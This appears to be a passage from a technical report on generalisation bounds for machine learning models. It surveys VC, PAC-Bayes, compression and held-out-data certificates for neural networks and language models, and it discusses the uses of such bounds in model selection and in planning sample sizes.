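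Most users of a bound also do not need it to be uniformly tight. If an algorithm favours one fixed hypothesis that happens to match random labels, it is correct by luck, and a high bound in that case does no practical harm.

### When the bound also depends on the algorithm

A formula that takes the algorithm into account can estimate the true error more accurately. If an algorithm always returns the same classifier, for example, the training error is an excellent estimate of the true error. Gastpar and colleagues show that this advantage disappears for some algorithms that learn well.

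In one of their examples, inputs are strings of d digits from 0 to 10, and the label is a weighted sum of the digits modulo 11. Any two different rules of this kind disagree on 10/11 of all inputs. The algorithm prefers a certain subset of the rules and returns a rule from that subset whenever one fits the sample. With fewer than d examples, some preferred rule usually fits even if the correct rule is not in the subset. The true error is then 10/11, but it is 0 if the algorithm finds the correct rule.

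Knowing the algorithm is not enough to tell which of these has happened. For some distributions, any estimate of the true error is off by about 0.45 or more with probability over 0.4, which is hardly better than tossing a coin to choose between 0 and 10/11. With two digits and two labels, the rules are parities, which depend on whether the number of 1s in certain positions is odd, and the estimate is off by at least 0.25 with probability at least 0.14.

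Under the general theorem, the more accurately an algorithm learns a suitable part of the class, the less accurately any formula can estimate the algorithm's true error across all distributions. The theorem requires the rest of the class to produce samples that are hard to tell apart from those of that part. Neural networks can represent parities, and some specially designed ones can learn a suitable subset by gradient descent, so the theorem applies to at least some networks.

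### What escapes these theorems

The theorems cover only formulas based on the training sample, so they do not rule out tight bounds that use held-out data. They also do not rule out tight bounds that assume something about the distribution that excludes the cases in which the algorithm fails, or something about the algorithm that implies it cannot learn the kind of subset that the trade-off requires. Gastpar and colleagues recommend that every new bound for overparameterised models state one of these two kinds of assumption.

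They interpret the non-vacuous PAC-Bayes bound that Dziugaite and Roy obtained on MNIST as depending on an unstated assumption of this sort. It could be that, on such data, gradient descent finds weights that are close to their starting point and can be changed slightly with little effect on the training error. A bound that is valid for every distribution may still be tight only where such an assumption holds.

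Gastpar and colleagues say that the bounds their first theorem covers include VC, Rademacher, norm, margin and fixed-prior PAC-Bayes bounds. They acknowledge that others may disagree, or may regard uniform tightness as unimportant because anyone can check how tight a bound is for a particular trained network. They also argue that, among existing bounds that depend on both the algorithm and the distribution, those that researchers can calculate accurately do not show which properties made learning succeed, and so offer little more than a validation set.

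### Responses from 2025 and 2026

Researchers now mostly accept that bounds over a fixed class are too loose, and they change what the bound depends on. *A Survey on Data-Dependent Worst-Case Generalization Bounds* covers guarantees for data-dependent sets of classifiers. A simple example is the set of classifiers with zero training error.

Another approach relies on algorithmic stability, which includes the uniform stability discussed in the previous section. *A Theory of Generalization in Deep Learning* (2026) rejects both approaches. It describes uniform-convergence bounds as vacuous at practical scale and objects that stability bounds need smoothness constants that are unavailable for neural network losses. *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems* (2026) argues that no single classical mechanism should be expected to explain every case,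 and tries to separate the cases that stability can explain from those it cannot.

Yu, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability*, bring the data distribution into the theory by relating generalisation to the size of the network needed to represent that distribution. They prove that for some distributions, the number of training examples required exceeds that size, so a small sample may not be enough even when a small network can fit the distribution.

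The bound of Bapu and colleagues falls outside the first theorem of Gastpar and colleagues, because it also depends on the test set.

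## Bounds that come close to the measured error

The VC bound adds the same complexity term for every classifier in a class. The tightest numerical bounds for neural networks instead use a term that depends on the trained classifier and on how much weight it had under a prior distribution fixed before anyone saw the data. On handwritten digits, the best of these bounds are now within about one percentage point of the measured error. But many of them apply to a modified version of the network or need examples held out from training.

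### Weights in place of a count

The countable-hypothesis bound that Wilson recommends gives each classifier h a weight P(h), fixed in advance, and adds this term to its training error:

t = √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2m )

By Hoeffding's inequality, the true error of h exceeds its training error by t or more with probability at most e^(−2mt²), which here equals δP(h). The weights P(h) add up to at most 1, so by the union bound the probability that any classifier exceeds its own limit is at most δ.

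Equal weights of 1/M give the same bound as the one for M classifiers. Unequal weights lower the bound for some classifiers and raise it for others. Any weights fixed in advance are valid, even if the training method doesn't use them, but the bound is tight only if training tends to return classifiers with large weights.

The weights can be chosen by file size, with each file of b bits getting the weight 2^(−b)/(b(b + 1)). The 2^b files of that length together weigh 1/(b(b + 1)), and these totals add up to 1 over all lengths. For a classifier stored in b bits, ln(1/P(h)) is then about b·ln 2 + 2 ln b, the expression Wilson uses. The architecture and the program that unpacks the file don't count towards b if they were fixed in advance. The table gives the complexity term for 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05.

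| File size | Complexity term |
|---|---|
| 30 bytes | 0.042 |
| 177 bytes | 0.10 |
| 1,000 bytes | 0.24 |
| 4,500 bytes | 0.50 |
| 6.9 megabytes | 19.6 |

The last row describes the network with three hidden layers from the random-label experiments, stored without compression. Reducing the term to 0.1 would require compressing the network by a factor of about 40,000 without making it much less accurate.

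### PAC-Bayes bounds

Storing every weight of a network precisely is wasteful if slightly different weights work equally well. A PAC-Bayes bound therefore applies to a probability distribution Q over classifiers. To make a prediction, one draws a classifier at random from Q, so the training error and the true error are both averages over Q. The complexity term contains the Kullback-Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P), the average over Q of ln(Q(h)/P(h)). It is zero if Q equals P and large if Q favours classifiers to which P gave little weight. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

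true error ≤ training error + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / 2m )

If Q puts all its probability on one classifier h, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), and the resulting bound is close to the countable-hypothesis bound. If Q is P restricted to a set S of classifiers, the divergence is ln(1/P(S)), where P(S) is the total probability P gives to S. A large set of good classifiers therefore has a smaller complexity term than any one of its members.

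The proof uses the relative entropy between a training error q and a true error p:

kl(q‖p) = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p))

1. For a fixed classifier, the average of e^(m·kl(q‖p)) over random samples is at most 2√m. Because P does not depend on the sample, the same limit holds after averaging over P. By Markov's inequality, the average over P on the actual sample is at most 2√m/δ, except with probability δ.
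2. For any function f and any Q, the average of f over Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of e^f over P. Taking f = m·kl(q‖p) limits the average relative entropy under Q to (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ))/m.
3. Relative entropy is convex, so the relative entropy between the average errors is no larger than that average. It is also at least 2(p − q)², which gives the formula with the square root.

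When the training error is small, using the limit on the relative entropy between the training and true error directly gives a tighter bound than converting it to a square-root bound. If the limit is 0.02 and the training error is zero, the true error is at most 0.02, while the square-root bound gives 0.10.

For neural networks, P and Q are usually normal distributions over the weights. If both have variance σ² for every weight, KL(Q‖P) is ‖w − w₀‖²/(2σ²), where w and w₀ are the means of Q and P. A larger σ reduces the divergence but can raise the training error. The bound is therefore small if training ends close to w₀, or in a flat region where large changes to the weights hardly affect the training error.

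### Sample compression

A third kind of bound uses training examples to describe the classifier. Suppose that training on only k of the m examples produces exactly the same classifier as training on all of them. The other m − k examples then resemble a test set, except that someone chose the k examples after seeing the data. A union bound over the C(m,k) possible choices corrects for this. If k was fixed in advance and the classifier makes no mistakes on the other examples,

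true error ≤ ( ln C(m,k) + ln(1/δ) ) / (m − k)

A sample compression bound applies to a classifier that can be reconstructed from k of its training examples. If the classifier makes no mistakes on the remaining examples, then for 50,000 training examples and δ = 0.05, the bound on its test error is 0.057 when k = 500 and 0.36 when k = 5,000. The bound does not depend on the number of parameters. Letting k depend on the data raises the bound very little, and using an exact binomial tail extends it to classifiers that make some mistakes.

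Support vector machines fit this scheme because the examples nearest the boundary determine the classifier. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2024), in *Sample Compression Unleashed*, applied it to deep networks using Pick-To-Learn, a method by Paccagnan and colleagues. Pick-To-Learn repeatedly adds the training example on which the current network has the largest loss to a small set and retrains the network on that set, until the network makes no errors on the remaining examples. Under the resulting bound, the gap is small because a few examples were enough to determine the network.

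### The first numerical certificates

Dziugaite and Roy obtained the first non-vacuous bounds for networks with far more parameters than training examples. They built on work by Langford and Caruana, who had taken trained networks with two hidden units and changed each weight, one at a time, until the training error rose by about one percentage point. In a large network, changing a single weight often has no visible effect, so Dziugaite and Roy adjusted all the weights together. Starting from ordinarily trained weights, they used gradient descent to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound over the centre of Q and a separate variance for each weight.

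On the two-class version of MNIST, their bounds on the true error were between 16% and 22% for a range of architectures, while bounds from held-out data were about 3%. Their bounds are loose, but they are computed from the same examples used for training and help explain why the networks generalise. The trained weights are surrounded by a large region of weight space in which the average training error is low. According to Wilson, the method gives vacuous bounds for networks trained on noisy labels, as it should. However, the guarantee applies to a network that draws new random weights for every prediction, not to the trained network itself.

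Wenda Zhou and colleagues (2019) compressed networks instead of making them random. Their bound for a compressed LeNet-5 on the full ten-class MNIST task was about 46%, against a test error of about 1%, according to a comparison in *Escaping Parameter Space* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Lotfi and colleagues (2022) reduced the bound to 11.6% by training networks within a random low-dimensional subspace, so that a short list of numbers determined all the weights. They then rounded those numbers and encoded them efficiently. Wilson notes that such bounds can improve as networks grow, because larger trained networks can be more compressible.

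For Lotfi and colleagues' error bound on CIFAR-10, Wilson quotes 16.6% and Göring and colleagues list about 58.2%. The figures probably differ because the lower one uses a prior P learned from part of the training data, while the higher one uses a prior chosen without any data.

Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues (2021) also learned P, and obtained the bound closest to the measured error on MNIST. They trained P on some of the examples and used the rest to calculate the bound. Göring and colleagues put this bound at about 2.3%, for a randomised network with a test error of about 1.4%.

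### Bounds for the network that training returned

Than and Phan (2025) used neither randomisation nor compression. They divide the input space into regions and derive a bound for the unmodified network. They call their bounds non-vacuous in the paper's title, but Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) describe them as vacuous in *Bound to Disagree*. When they used held-out data to construct the regions, they obtained error bounds of 86.6% on MNIST and 90.6% on CIFAR-10, compared with the 90% error of random guessing among ten classes. The two bounds are almost equal, although CIFAR-10 is a much harder task.

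Bazinet and colleagues certify an unmodified network by comparing it with a substitute that has a good bound of its own. If the network is wrong on some input, then either the substitute is wrong too or the two disagree. Therefore

true error of network ≤ true error of substitute + probability that they disagree

Measuring disagreement requires new inputs but no labels, and the test-set bound turns the measured disagreement rate into an upper limit. The table shows the limits, all at 99% confidence, for a convolutional network on MNIST with a test error of 0.5% and a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a test error of 5.8%.

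| Substitute | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Network trained on a random subset of the data | 1.79% | 17.36% |
| Compressed network | 3.45% | 35.06% |
| Network from Pick-To-Learn | 3.90% | 57.13% |
| Randomised network with a PAC-Bayes bound | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Network trained on a selected subset of the data | 21.50% | 81.72% |

A norm-based bound for the same two networks is about 3 million on MNIST and 4 × 10^19 on CIFAR-10, while the largest possible error is 1.

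Part of the remaining slack arises because an input that the substitute gets wrong and the network gets right adds to both terms of the sum. The compressed network for CIFAR-10 has a test error of 14.95%. If that were its true error, it would have to disagree with the ResNet-18 on at least 9.1% of inputs, so the sum could not fall below about 24%, however much data Bazinet and colleagues had.

### Certificates from a network's features

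Göring and colleagues derive their bounds from the list of numbers that a network computes for each image just before its final layer, called the image's features or representation. A nearest-neighbour classifier can use these features directly, by taking a majority vote among the k labelled images with the most similar features.

Their bound for a network trained from scratch uses five additional networks. They split the training data into five parts and train each additional network on four of them, leaving one part out. For each, they measure three rates:

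- how often the nearest-neighbour classifier mislabels images in the part left out;
- how often it disagrees with the additional network on those images;
- how often the additional network disagrees with the one trained on all the data, on new unlabelled images.

The original network can be wrong only if at least one of these failures occurs, so its error is at most the sum of their true rates. A test-set bound on each rate allows for chance in the measurement. On CIFAR-10, the resulting bound is 13.0% for a ResNet-18 with a test error of 4.7%, and 12.4% for a ResNet-50 with a test error of 4.3%. The gaps are 8.3 and 8.0 percentage points, although the abstract attributes the 8.0-point gap to the ResNet-18. The ResNet-50's three measured rates, 5.7%, 1.8% and 1.2%, add up to 8.7%, and the allowances for chance presumably account for the rest of the 12.4%.

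Networks with poor features get weak bounds. A small vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100 has a test error of 37.1% and a bound of 99.3%, slightly above the 99% error expected from guessing among 100 classes. The abstract also describes the CIFAR-100 bounds as the first non-vacuous ones the team knows of. That claim needs to be limited to unmodified networks, as it is elsewhere in the paper, because the paper's table lists a bound of 94.6% by Lotfi and colleagues.

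A simpler bound applies when the features were learned from other data. Göring and colleagues built a nearest-neighbour classifier from 80% of a set of labelled images, using features from DINOv2, a large pretrained image model that they left unchanged. They tested the classifier on the other 20%. On ImageNet, which has a thousand classes, the test error was 20.9% and the bound was 23.1%. On CIFAR-10, the test error was 0.9% and the bound was 1.4%.

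This second method is a test-set bound, because the classifier depends on the evaluation images only through the choice among seven values of k, which a union bound covers. The width of the margin confirms this, since most of its increase on ImageNet-V2, the replication by Recht and colleagues, is due to sample size. The bound there lies 5.5 points above the error instead of about 2.2. ImageNet-V2 has only 10,000 images, which leaves 2,000 for evaluation. At the measured error of 37.5%, the formula used by Göring and colleagues gives a margin of 5.5 points for 2,000 images and 2.6 for 10,000, although they attribute the increase to the harder setting.

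### How much comes from held-out data

Lampert, Cairney-Leeming and Zakerinia (2026), in *From Privacy to Generalization*, object to bounds that learn P on one part of the data and evaluate the bound on another. Such bounds are valid, but they do not explain why P fits new data, because the analysis starts after P has been learned. In deep networks, Q also tends to stay close to the learned P, so the bound in effect evaluates P on held-out data.

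Bazinet and colleagues' experiments support this objection. Their PAC-Bayes substitute for CIFAR-10 started from a network trained on 60% or 70% of the training images. The divergence between Q and P averaged 1.6, equivalent to a 2.3-bit description, so the remaining images hardly changed the network. Their compressed substitute took up about 30 bytes, but those bytes encode only the adjustments made after training on half of the images. They acknowledge that these adjustments improved the network marginally, if at all. The best substitute was the network trained on a random subset. Because the choice of subset did not depend on the data, the other examples are an ordinary test set, and the bound has no complexity term.

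The held-out images would give much tighter bounds if their labels were used. Bazinet and colleagues set aside about 9,000 CIFAR-10 images to measure disagreement. As a labelled test set, these images would bound the ResNet-18's error at about 6.5% instead of 17.36%. Göring and colleagues use the 10,000 standard test images without their labels. With the labels, the bound for their ResNet-50 would be about 4.7% instead of 12.4%. Both methods have a practical advantage only when unlabelled images are plentiful and every labelled image is needed for training.

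To bound the whole learning process without holding out data, Lampert and colleagues learn P on the same examples that enter the bound, using differentially private training. This training limits each example's effect on every update and adds random noise, so P can contain only limited information about the sample. They add an upper limit on that information, called max-information, to KL(Q‖P).

On MNIST, private training reduced the bound for a network with 1.2 million parameters from 32.5% to 23.3%. On CIFAR-10, the bounds were 71.6%, 78.2% and 75.7% for networks with about 10,000, 5.9 million and 13.2 million parameters. For the two larger networks, a P chosen without data gave only vacuous bounds. Much of each bound is training error, which is 14.4% for the 23.3% bound and 53.4% for the 71.6% bound. The noise required for the guarantee makes the networks less accurate.

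The next table compares the main results for images. For Lampert and colleagues, the error is the training error.

| Bound | Data | Error | Bound | Object certified | Uses held-out data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST, two classes | at most about 3% | 16–22% | Randomised network | No |
| Wenda Zhou and colleagues | MNIST | 1% | 46% | Compressed network | No |
| Lotfi and colleagues | MNIST | 1% | 11.6% | Compressed network | No |
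| Lampert and colleagues | MNIST | 14.4% | 23.3% | Randomised network | No |
| Pérez-Ortiz and colleagues | MNIST | 1.4% | 2.3% | Randomised network | Yes |
| Bazinet and colleagues | MNIST | 0.5% | 1.8% | Network as trained | Yes |
| Göring and colleagues | MNIST | 0.6% | 2.6% | Network as trained | Yes |
| Lampert and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 53.4% | 71.6% | Randomised network | No |
| Bazinet and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 5.8% | 17.4% | Network as trained | Yes |
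| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 4.3% | 12.4% | Network as trained | Yes |
| Göring and colleagues | CIFAR-100 | 19.4% | 44.6% | Network as trained | Yes |
| Göring and colleagues | ImageNet | 20.9% | 23.1% | Nearest-neighbour classifier | Yes |

On MNIST, every bound below 5% uses held-out data, and the best bound without it is 11.6%. This pattern is consistent with the results of Gastpar and colleagues, because their limits on uniformly tight bounds apply only to formulas calculated from the training sample.

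Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker (2026, *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds*) also avoid held-out data. They use formal verification to bound how much replacing a few training examples could change a trained network. Their bounds are orders of magnitude tighter than other rigorous bounds based on stability. However, the bounds apply to the average gap over all possible training samples, not to the gap of a particular trained network.

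### Measuring the gap and explaining it

A test-set bound is equally tight whether or not anyone understands why the network generalises. Göring and colleagues say their proof belongs to the tradition of bounds that use held-out data, and they look for an explanation in the bound's separate terms. They trained ResNet-18s of increasing width on CIFAR-10, sometimes with 10% or 20% of the labels randomised. Test error can rise and then fall again as width increases. The nearest-neighbour error fell steadily as width increased, and only the disagreement between the nearest-neighbour classifier and the network peaked, near the width at which networks begin to fit all the training labels. The temporary rise in test error therefore seems to come from the final layer rather than the features.

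In another experiment, Göring and colleagues added a penalty that pushes the representations of same-class images apart. Six-layer networks trained on photographs of house numbers still fitted nearly all the training labels, but their test accuracy fell towards chance as the nearest-neighbour error rose. They conclude that the arrangement of classes in the representation is a cause of generalisation. The experiment is suggestive, but the penalty acts on every hidden layer and may damage more than this arrangement. Göring and colleagues leave open why ordinary training produces good representations.

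One proposed reason that PAC-Bayes bounds on randomised networks are loose is that the final layer is more sensitive to noise than the features are, which limits how much randomness Q, the distribution over weights, can contain. Adding noise to the weights of a ResNet-18 reduced its accuracy to 67%, while a nearest-neighbour classifier using the same noisy features was still 84% accurate.

The bounds based on flatness or compression come closer to explaining the gap, because they derive a low true error from a property of the classifier and its performance on the training data. But they leave open why training finds flat or compressible solutions. They are also looser. On MNIST, the bound for the compressed network of Lotfi and colleagues is about 11 points above the measured error.

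### Language models

Compression bounds also work for language models, with some changes. A language model's usual loss has no upper limit, because the probability it assigns to the correct next token can be arbitrarily close to zero. Lotfi and colleagues (2024) capped the loss by mixing the model's probabilities with a small, equal probability for every token. They also compressed the trainable part of the model. According to Wilson, later work has produced non-vacuous bounds for models with billions of parameters and handled the dependence between tokens in a text. He also cites Finzi and colleagues (2025) as showing that such bounds are consistent with the Chinchilla scaling laws, which describe how loss falls with more parameters and data.

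Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, propose a different measure of complexity based on a sparse autoencoder. This second network rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. If the data activate k of the D features, the complexity term depends on k·ln(eD/k), an upper limit on the logarithm of the number of ways to choose k features from D. For GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B, the bounds become non-vacuous with about 50,000 evaluation samples.

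Both the language model and the autoencoder are fixed before the evaluation, so a test-set bound would need no such term. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal concede that Hoeffding's inequality would give a tighter result, but argue that it offers no structural insight. But their bound is weak evidence that sparse features are linked to generalisation, because they chose to add the term that links the two, and a test-set bound remains valid when any positive quantity is added to it.

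*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) bounds the accuracy of language models after a common form of further training, in which the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check and training makes successful attempts more likely. The model chooses its tokens at random, so the same prompt can lead to both right and wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the random numbers as an additional input, drawn from a distribution that does not depend on the model. The answer is then a fixed function of the prompt, the random numbers and the model, so the countable-hypothesis argument applies.

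The teacher was Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, trained further in the usual way. A student was trained to imitate it by changing the same base model through very few adjustable numbers, each rounded to one of five levels. The bound depends only on the size of this compressed change. On average, it was 14,796 times smaller than the teacher's change, and the student kept 84–97% of the teacher's accuracy.

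In mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, the guaranteed accuracy was 6–11% below the student's measured accuracy and 9–51% above the base model's. The four large training sets, which contain between 439,000 and 2.5 million problems, contributed to these results. With a complexity term of 0.05, the countable-hypothesis bound allows a description of about 400 bytes for 450,000 examples, but only about 40 bytes for 50,000.

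The bound of Zhu and colleagues uses the training problems themselves, so it offers a reason why the student's improvement carries over to new problems, namely that a very small change to the base model is enough to produce it. The bound does not cover the more accurate teacher or explain the base model's abilities. Its proof also requires that the base model did not depend on the sampled problems. If some of them were in the pretraining data, the preference was not fixed in advance and the proof does not apply.

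## What a loose bound is still good for

Held-out examples usually bound a single trained classifier's true error more tightly than a VC bound does. But researchers also use VC bounds to decide whether a class can be learned, choose between models, certify small models, plan sample sizes and understand learning, and how much the looseness matters depends on the use.

### Showing that learning is possible

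Given enough examples, a learner that minimises training error over a class with finite VC dimension d comes close to the best classifier in the class under every distribution. The proof requires only that the complexity term shrink to zero as the number of examples m grows. If the term were ten times as large, the same guarantee would require over a hundred times as many examples, but the bound would still prove that the class can be learned.

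If d is infinite, no such guarantee is possible, because for every m the class shatters some set of 2m points. As in the birthday example, the learner can see m examples and still have to guess half of the labels, so its expected error can be at least one quarter even though some classifier in the class makes no mistakes.

*VC Theoretical Explanation of Double Descent* (Lee and Cherkassky, 2022) describes finite VC dimension as necessary and sufficient for good generalisation. This is true only of guarantees that cover every distribution. Bousquet and colleagues showed that for some classes of infinite VC dimension, error falls exponentially with sample size under each fixed distribution.

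The VC dimension is a better guide to whether a class is PAC learnable than the number of parameters, since the class based on sin(ax) has one parameter but infinite VC dimension, and is not PAC learnable. However, a finite VC dimension does not show whether 55,000 images are enough to train the MNIST network.

### Structural risk minimisation

Structural risk minimisation is a method from VC theory for choosing between models. It starts with a nested sequence of classes, such as decision trees with at most one split, at most two, and so on. In each class, the learner finds the classifier with the lowest training error and adds the class's complexity term to that error. The learner then returns the classifier with the lowest total.

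The table shows an example with m = 2,000 and δ = 0.05. The training and true errors are assumed, and the bound is the general form of the VC bound.

| VC dimension | Training error | True error | VC bound | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.447 | 0.137 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.306 | 0.226 |
| 100 | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.517 | 0.397 |

The method chooses the model with d = 20, which is the best of the three, although its bound is almost four times its true error. Slack shared by all the models doesn't affect the choice. For example, adding 1 to every bound would make them all vacuous, but the method would still choose the same model.

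Differences in slack between models can change which one the method chooses. Suppose the simplest model had a training error of 0.12 and a true error of 0.13. Its bound would be 0.267, so the method would choose it, although the model with d = 20 has a true error 0.05 lower. The slack in the VC bound tends to increase with d, so the method tends to choose models that are too simple. For networks with d of at least 2m, the complexity term is always 1.18, so the method cannot choose between two networks that make no training errors.

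### Comparison with hold-out selection

Kearns, Mansour and colleagues (1997) tested a rule of this kind on artificial data in *An Experimental and Theoretical Comparison of Model Selection Methods*. The inputs were random numbers between 0 and 1. The correct label alternated across 100 segments of equal width, and noise flipped 20% of the labels. Class d contained all functions that change label at most d times, and an efficient algorithm found the function in each class with the lowest training error.

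They compared three ways of choosing d:

- Vapnik's rule minimises the training error plus a penalty that depends on d/m and the training error.
- Minimum description length minimises the number of bits needed to describe the function and its mistakes.
- Hold-out selection trains on 90% of the examples and chooses the function with the fewest mistakes on the other 10%.

The penalty in Vapnik's original rule contains a factor of ln(2m/d) + 1, which Kearns and colleagues removed because it made the rule uncompetitive. With the factor included, training error plus penalty at 2,000 examples is about 0.7 for the correct class (d = 100, training error slightly below 0.2) and about 0.5 for a function that never changes label. The correct class has the lower total only from about 5,000 examples.

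No method was best at every sample size. Minimum description length had the lowest error up to about 1,000 examples, and the modified Vapnik rule had the lowest from there to about 2,500. Beyond that, all three performed similarly. The Vapnik rule chose too few label changes at first and reached 100 at about 1,500 examples. Minimum description length fitted the noise and chose about 650 changes at 2,000 examples. Hold-out selection was never the best, but it stayed fairly close to the best method.

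Adjusting the constant did not solve the problem. Halving the penalty in Vapnik's rule reduced the error on small samples, but the rule then overfitted on larger ones.

Kearns and colleagues also proved that every rule based only on training error and d/m fails on at least one of two problems, by an amount that does not shrink with more data. In the first problem, the correct label is the same for every input but the observed labels are noisy, so more complex functions have lower training error and higher true error. In the second, training error stays level until d reaches half the sample size, and true error becomes low only at that point. A rule that selects a complex enough function in the second problem also selects one that is too complex in the first. Hold-out selection succeeds on both because it measures error on data that was not used for training.

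Holding out data leaves fewer examples for training. With a fraction γ of the m examples held out, the hold-out method's error is at most that of any other method trained on (1 − γ)m examples, plus a margin of order √(ln(m/δ)/(γm)). This guarantee is weak if holding out data leaves the learner just short of a sample size at which error drops suddenly, as it does in some of the learning curves of Haussler and colleagues.

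### The dispute over regression

In their textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* (2001), Trevor Hastie, Robert Tibshirani and Jerome Friedman compared structural risk minimisation with AIC and BIC, two standard criteria that penalise the number of parameters. They concluded that structural risk minimisation "performs poorly overall".

Vladimir Cherkassky and Yunqian Ma challenged this in *Comparison of Model Selection for Regression* (2003), with new comparisons of the three methods. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman, who wrote the textbook, replied in *Note on "Comparison of Model Selection for Regression"* (2003). They complained that the article was largely a protest against a two-page section, but admitted "careless errors" in their own simulation. Cherkassky and Ma had found some of these using source code that the three had supplied. After correcting the errors, Hastie, Tibshirani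 and Friedman changed their verdict to "the performance of SRM is mixed".

The revised conclusion agrees with Kearns and colleagues' results for classification. Neither comparison shows that a VC penalty is the best general way to choose a model, or that it is useless.

### Double descent

As a model grows, its test error may fall, rise to a peak near the size at which it first fits all the training data, and then fall again. Lee and Cherkassky argue that VC bounds fully explain this pattern, called double descent, although the second fall seems to contradict VC theory because larger models usually have a larger VC dimension.

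They trained linear classifiers on N random features of MNIST images to distinguish 5s from 8s, using 800 training images. They estimated the VC dimension as the smaller of N and the squared length of the weight vector, plus 1. While N is small, the estimate grows with N. Once there are more features than images, least-squares training picks the shortest weight vector that fits the data, and this gets shorter as N increases. The estimate then falls, and with it the bound, which for zero training error is

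true error ≤ (3d/m) · (ln(m/d) + 1)

This formula followed the measured curves well, including the peak at N = 800 for least squares. With 2,000 features, the squared weight length was 3.3 and the test error was 3.7%. With d = 3.3, the formula gives 8.0%.

One objection to treating this as a success for the VC bound is that Lee and Cherkassky chose the constants by experiment. Vapnik's worst-case constants give 11.9% in the same case. With still smaller constants, the formula fitted clean data better but fell below the measured error when 5% of the labels were wrong. A formula with constants chosen this way models the error but no longer guarantees an upper bound on it.

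Halving all the weights and the offset of a linear classifier leaves its predictions unchanged, so limiting the length of the weights does not reduce the VC dimension as defined in this report, which remains N + 1. The squared length limits a different quantity, which counts only labellings achieved with a margin. Lee and Cherkassky mention that this quantity is usually called the fat-shattering dimension. They also measure the weights after training, whereas the VC bound requires the class of classifiers to be fixed before training.

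The estimate also assumes that every feature vector is at most 1 long. Lee and Cherkassky rescaled each feature to between −1 and 1, but a vector of 2,000 such features can be up to 45 long. If the vectors are longer than 1, the squared weight length must be multiplied by their squared length. At a length of 10, the estimate would be 330 instead of 3.3, and the formula would give a vacuous bound of 2.3.

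Wilson says that PAC-Bayes and countable-hypothesis bounds explain double descent, because larger networks can be more compressible, but that VC dimension does not. In both Wilson's account and the one based on VC dimension, test error falls again because training finds simpler solutions in larger models, but the accounts differ on whether VC dimension measures that simplicity.

### Certifying small models

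Leboeuf and colleagues recommend VC bounds for decision trees and rule lists partly because people can inspect such models before using them where health or safety is at stake. They report that their bound is almost never vacuous, even with 100 examples.

An informative bound can still be weaker than the limit a small test set gives. The table uses their exact-tail bound with a ghost sample as large as the training sample. The last column shows how many held-out examples are needed for a limit at least as tight, assuming no mistakes on the training or held-out set and δ = 0.05.

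| VC dimension | Training examples | Bound from training data | Equivalent held-out examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100 | 0.24 | 11 |
| 10 | 2,000 | 0.051 | 58 |
| 50 | 2,000 | 0.184 | 15 |

The main advantage of the VC bound over a test set is that someone can try thousands of decision trees on the same data, in any order, and the bound still applies to the one they choose. In the comments on *The State of Tight Bounds*, a defender of bounds describes a manager judging an employee's solution to a learning problem. A good fit to the training data is not convincing, because the employee may have memorised the data, but a bound gives the manager a check that is rarely wrong.

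Such a certificate is easy to misread. With δ = 0.05, the bound fails on at most 5% of all samples, but it can fail on a larger share of the samples that produce a low training error. If only one sample in ten produces a training error of zero, up to half of those could be failures. Another commenter describes a "VC insurance company" that insures classifiers after seeing their training results and so has no guarantee of making money. Test-set bounds can be misread in the same way.

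### Planning sample sizes

According to van Erven (2026), in *Machine Learning Theory 2026 Lecture 7*, the number of examples needed to come within ε of the best classifier in a class is roughly

m ≈ (d + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

This formula leaves out constant factors, so it is better for comparing sample sizes than for setting one. Doubling the VC dimension roughly doubles the required sample size, and halving ε quadruples it. For d = 50 and ε = δ = 0.05, the formula gives about 21,000 examples, while the general form of the VC bound requires about 202,000 for a complexity term of 0.05. Kontorovich and Pinelis show that no learner can guarantee an excess error of 0.05 on every distribution with fewer than about 580 examples. The VC requirement is about 350 times this lower limit.

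The VC bound gives little support to the common rule of thumb of collecting ten examples per unit of VC dimension. At that ratio, the general complexity term is 0.63 for large samples. Even for a classifier with no training errors, the exact-tail bound with equal samples is about 0.47.

Lee and Cherkassky mention the same ratio when they compare two kinds of bound. Leaving out constants and logarithms, they put the excess error at about 10% for bounds of order d/m and about 33% for bounds of order √(d/m). Their own formula for zero training error gives 0.99.

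Lower limits and experiments are more favourable to the rule. At ten examples per unit, the lower limit on excess error under the worst coin-flip distribution is only about 0.05. In the experiment by Kearns and colleagues, with 20% of the labels wrong, the modified Vapnik rule found the right number of label changes at about 15 examples per unit.

Ten examples per unit of VC dimension is a reasonable starting point for small hypothesis classes, but this rule comes from experience, not from the VC bound. It is a poor guide for neural networks. The MNIST network had at most 0.023 examples per unit, yet its test error was 1.5%.

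### Insight into learning

Bottou concedes that held-out data almost always give the best estimate of true error, because the tighter confidence interval easily makes up for the smaller training set. If there are too few examples to hold any out, he recommends using cross-validation to train several classifiers, each with a different part of the data left out, and averaging their predictions.

He instead values bounds because trying to make them more accurate "forces us to describe new phenomena and acquire new insights". His example is the overlap between the error patterns in his MNIST experiment. He expects that accurate bounds or efficient learning algorithms will have to account for this overlap.

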